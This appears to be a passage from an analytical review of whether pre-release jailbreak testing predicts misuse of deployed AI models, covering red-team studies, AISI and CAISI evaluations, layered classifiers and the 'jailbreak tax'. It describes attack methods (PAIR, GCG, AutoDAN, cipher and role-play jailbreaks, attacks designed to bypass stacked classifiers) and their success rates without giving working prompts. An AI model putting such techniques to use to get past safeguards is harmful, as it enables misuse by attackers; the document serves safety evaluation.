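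Money isn't much of an obstacle either. Gautam and colleagues spent $116 and about 15 hours producing both of their prompt sets. The testers in the 2024 study needed an average of 13 to 17 minutes per successful jailbreak.

Automated attackers can also make up for a low success rate by trying many goals. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes a campaign over 7,826 harmful goals, using known methods such as TAP. The study counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful responses and Claude Fable 5 gave 620. Fable 5's responses covered at most 8% of the goals, but an attacker would still have 620 harmful answers without any expert help.

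The distinction between typical and expert attackers also matters less once an expert shares a working prompt. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families. Finding such a strategy may take hundreds of attempts, but everyone else can then copy it. Static tests are more useful than the adaptive experiments suggest, because they measure resistance to people who copy known prompts, provided the stored prompts are up to date.

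How much the typical attacker matters depends on the harm. If a model writes insults or simple scam emails, the total damage depends on how many people succeed, so a defence that stops most of them does a lot of good. If the request is for help with a biological weapon, one success could be enough, and an attacker has a reason to keep trying. A developer should judge a model's resistance to such requests by how well it withstands the best attackers, who have a large budget and know the safeguards.

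Developers who release a model's weights have less reason to rely on attacks taking too much time or money. They can't limit how fast someone queries a downloaded copy or cut off access to it by suspending an account, so an attacker can run GCG or an agent-designed successor on it for as long as they like.

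## Evidence from deployed systems

No published study seems to have checked whether models with lower attack success rates before release are jailbroken less often afterwards. The closest evidence comes from outsiders' attacks on released models. These tests mostly identify the same models as very weak. They give less assurance about strong models, because experts needed only six hours to jailbreak one on which 1,500 combinations of known techniques later failed.

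### How a product differs from the tested model

A gate usually tests a model with one set of instructions and short conversations. A product adds other things that change how often jailbreaks succeed:

| Part of the product | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that check messages and replies | Fewer jailbreaks succeed, mainly in the subjects the classifiers cover |
| System prompt | More or fewer succeed, depending on the wording |
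| Long conversations | More succeed, because the attacker can build on earlier replies |
| Tools | Harmful work can look like an ordinary task, so the model may not refuse |
| Account monitoring and bans | Attacks that need many tries become harder |
| Updates | Known jailbreaks stop working, but new weaknesses can appear |

A release gate that tests a model only with questions can miss how it behaves with tools. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tests models for the US government. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), this open-weight Chinese model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it tools and ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack.

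Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much an ordinary system prompt can matter. They used PAIR, the genetic AutoDAN and an attack called LAA to make jailbreak prompts for 50 AdvBench goals against seven open models in their default state. They then replayed the same prompts after giving each model a system prompt that described a personality trait, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness. These system prompts had nothing to do with safety, and plain harmful requests never succeeded with any of them. These are some of the results for LAA:

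| Model | Default state | Lowest of five personalities | Highest of five personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

A release gate that tested Llama-2-7B in its default state would have passed the model, but the same prompts could jailbreak it more than half the time when someone asked it to be conscientious.

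In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default state's. That is roughly what one would expect if the default state were as safe as the others, because it would then have the highest rate of the six states about one time in six, or in 3 or 4 of the 21 combinations. So the default state isn't unusually safe, but a result from any single state is a poor guide to the rest.

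The increases in success rate are stronger evidence than the decreases, because a new search might have succeeded more often than the replayed attacks did. For example, AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% with one of the personalities.

Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts from a public collection on Llama-2-13B, where LAA's default rate was 14%. A prompt for a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 percentage points, and one for a performance engineer lowered it by 10. They suggest reporting how much the rate varies, using

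SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rate across states)

For Llama-2-7B, the six LAA rates have a standard deviation of 0.20, so its SSI is 0.60. A high SSI only means that a model is consistent; Vicuna, for example, scores 0.98 because the attack nearly always works on it.

These models are small and mostly old, and Park and colleagues didn't test any live product. Still, a developer whose customers write their own system prompts should probably rerun part of the release gate with a sample of those prompts.

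### Layers of safeguards

A gate can also go wrong when it tests the whole product, because a standard attack may fail against the classifiers without showing how strong they are. FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this together. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, put one classifier in front of an open model, Qwen3-14B, and another behind it. They then attacked this system with requests that had clearly catastrophic uses:

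| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Existing attack based on persuasion, 40 tries per request | 0% |
| New attack designed for layered safeguards | 71% |
| New attack, prepared on a substitute system | 33% |

The 0% result would have passed any gate. The conditions also favoured the defender, since the classifiers were strict enough to block 15% of a set of harmless requests, which would be impractical in most products. However, the classifiers were smaller than those a large company could afford, and the 71% attack took 507 hours to prepare on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 15 hours for the 33% attack.

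The layers provided some protection, because the new attack succeeded less often against them than the existing one did against the model without classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues report that the same general approach also exposed weaknesses in two live systems from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

### How long experts need

AISI also attacks leading systems in partnership with their developers and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its experts had found one in every system they had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, AISI researcher Davies compared different kinds of request. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covers a more recent case.

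| System | Type of request | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024 or 2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is good evidence that safeguards can improve a lot. But AISI chose the two systems it compared, and it reports that basic public jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. The difference between subjects is just as important for a release gate, because a model that takes hours to jailbreak for biology and minutes for everything else could get a good or a bad ASR depending on which goals the test includes.

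More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them.

### When an automated test finds nothing

FAR.AI attacked live commercial models in June and July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. It combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 variants, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced tester. A variant counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

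| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 chosen by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The test clearly separates two weak models from four stronger ones. Its results also contradict SpaceXAI's rate of below 1% for standard jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, since 77% of the tester's variants were universal. An update can improve a model's resistance in one subject but not in others. The tester's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four subjects.

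The zeros are harder to interpret. AISI had found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. A configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming how well the final version worked.

GPT-5.6 seems to have a similar history. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

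This pattern is less surprising given FAR.AI's method, which excluded attacks guided by the target's replies or internals, such as PAIR and GCG. FAR.AI's judge also missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels. If those misses were spread evenly across variants, a variant that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. Hundreds of variants passed the threshold, so the misses can't have been that even, but some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. FAR.AI warns that meeting its minimum standard doesn't make a model secure.

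### DeepSeek and other open models

DeepSeek's models probably provide the best example of an automated success rate that later tests supported. In early 2025, Cisco ran an automated attack on DeepSeek R1 and reported a 100% success rate. The test used only 50 HarmBench goals, according to SecurityWeek, and the same attack succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1.

A US government evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found a similar gap that September. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US models. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported success rates of 98% to 100% against a successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked without changes.

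DeepSeek's later models were also weak against jailbreaks, as Cisco's result suggested they would be. But this is evidence from one developer, whose models had an unusually high attack success rate, so it doesn't show that a release gate can distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 5%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results also depended heavily on the test. It refused every plain request in FAR.AI's test, so it would have passed a test without jailbreaks. It also looked resilient in the MLCommons benchmark, which averages strong attacks with weak ones.

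Stored prompts have become even less informative for the better models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, replayed JailbreakBench's PAIR and GCG prompts on four models, and none succeeded on three of them. The fourth was apparently DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Old prompts may still expose a very weak model, but they can't rank models that all score zero.

The government comparisons mix the effects of safety training with those of product safeguards. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the US models with their usual product safeguards and the Chinese models without any added ones, because people who download an open model would normally run it that way. CAISI also ran its own copies of DeepSeek's models in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so DeepSeek's own service might have given different results. Anyone who has the weights can also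 remove a model's refusals altogether, so a jailbreak rate understates how easy an open model is to misuse.

### Jailbreaks that users find

Developers also learn about jailbreaks from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 jailbreaks collected at Anthropic, 15 of them from the company's bug bounty. Most of the 28 disguise the request with a code or cipher, which GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR don't normally do. A release gate that uses only those three could miss a class of attacks that people have tried on a live product.

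Bounty hunters aren't typical users, because they know that classifiers will read their messages and so have a reason to use ciphers. Role-play prompts dominate the collections that researchers have gathered from the public, and the genetic version of AutoDAN starts from a role-play prompt.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer work on Anthropic's products. The company's current classifier stopped nearly all attempts when the researchers tried them with 25 harmful biology requests. The main exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from AISI researchers, which got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models. Testing only known user jailbreaks would therefore have made the classifier look much stronger than it was against the most capable attack.

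### How good the answers are

A successful jailbreak may still produce a poor answer. Researchers call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60% with one, the jailbreak tax, or relative loss in accuracy, is 25%. Researchers usually measure it on harmless questions with known answers, because checking whether instructions for a weapon would work is difficult and dangerous.

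Nikolić and colleagues introduced the term "jailbreak tax" in 2025 for the drop in a model's performance after a jailbreak, and found that the drop was very large for some attacks. Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller drop on newer models and concluded that developers shouldn't count on it for protection.

| | Nikolić and colleagues, 2025 | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
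| Attacks | Eight, including PAIR and TAP | 28, none of which needs a model to write the prompt |
| Questions | Mathematics and biology | Multiple-choice science, mostly biology |
| Tax | From near zero to over 90%, depending on the attack | Average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort |

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The largest jailbreak taxes in the 2025 paper came from attacks that use a model to rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP, and the 2026 paper didn't test any attacks of that kind. The rewritten request can drift from the original question, and a stronger target model wouldn't necessarily fix that.

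The type of question probably matters too. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a tax above 90% is hardly possible on such a test. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and used the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might, which would tend to lower the tax.

Their comparison between models is still good evidence that the tax shrinks as models improve. Much of the tax on weaker models came from ciphers they couldn't decode, and stronger models could decode more of them. On all five sets of questions, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort did better on average with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. An attacker may therefore get better answers from a jailbroken new model than from an older model that answers without a jailbreak.

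For a release gate, equal success rates under different attacks can represent different amounts of danger. GCG's suffixes caused almost no loss of accuracy on any of the Claude models, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. PAIR's successes may often be much less useful to the attacker. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless questions and evasion on harmful ones, though, so they did not directly check whether the harmful answers were correct.

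Government tests give mixed evidence on whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. CAISI found that the best public jailbreak often reduced the amount of relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers. But the requests were harmful, so the missing detail may reflect partial refusal rather than reduced ability. AISI found that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its experts kept working until they had a jailbreak of that quality, so the result partly follows from how AISI defined success.

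Less is known about how jailbreaks affect performance on long tasks with tools. In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's performance on one such task by an average of 40%. But according to Penligent's account of the GPT-5.6 system card, AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long cyber tasks with little apparent loss of performance. The loss may depend heavily on whether the attacker designed the jailbreak for such tasks.

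### From an answer to harm

An accurate answer does harm only if someone can use it. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible instructions than those with only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with a model would have. The model helped substantially with one step, but a person would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

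Harm also depends on what the model can do. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and completed the whole attack in one attempt in ten. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps with their product safeguards switched off. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks would usually be harder to attack. But a failed refusal could do more damage on a stronger model, even if both models had the same ASR.

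FAR.AI cites cases in which individuals used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in their operations, and states used them for cyberattacks. These cases show that misuse happens, but not how often it required a jailbreak. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, and neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 needed a jailbreak to work on software exploits. A count of jailbreaks would leave out harm from requests that models answer without one.

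### Does a score before release predict misuse afterwards?

A direct test would record the attack success rate (ASR) of many models before release and compare each with that model's rate of successful jailbreaks in public use. The closest published work is OpenAI's simulation of deployment, in which deliberately difficult prompts predicted whether forbidden content would increase or decrease barely better than chance. That is discouraging for a release gate, but the study measured misbehaviour in ordinary use, most of which does not result from jailbreaks.

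In FAR.AI's data on Grok and Gemini, random variants tended to succeed most in the same subjects as the tester's variants, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten combinations of model and subject. Automated tests that use random variants may therefore find the same weak points as an expert. But both sets of variants used the same techniques, and the correlation leaves out the models that resisted nearly every attack. It is also a correlation between two tests, neither of which measured misuse.

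The main obstacle to a better study is that only the developers have the logs. They have good reasons to protect users' privacy and little incentive to publish how often their safeguards fail.

Even a developer with full access can count only the jailbreaks it detects. Take an invented example with two products that receive the same number of requests:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 1,000 | 2,000 |
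| Share the developer detects | 60% | 20% |
| Jailbreaks in the developer's records | 600 | 400 |

Product B has twice as many jailbreaks but looks safer, so a gate could predict the true numbers perfectly and still appear to rank the products incorrectly. Human review of a random sample of conversations would help, although successful jailbreaks may be so rare that even a large sample contains only a few.

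Safeguards also change after release, as they did for GPT-5.5, so a launch-day score may be out of date a month later. FAR.AI warns that attackers can try another model when one refuses them, so a model's misuse rate depends partly on how easy its competitors are to jailbreak. A popular model may also attract more attackers than an obscure one with the same weaknesses.

Finally, there are few models to compare. With the seven in FAR.AI's test, a correlation between ASR and misuse would have to exceed about 0.75 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Four of the seven had no universal jailbreaks, so their scores couldn't explain any differences in misuse among those four. Developers also hold back or fix some of the versions that do worst in testing, so those versions produce no public misuse to count. Including many small updates would enlarge the sample, but successive versions of one model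 are too similar to count as independent cases.
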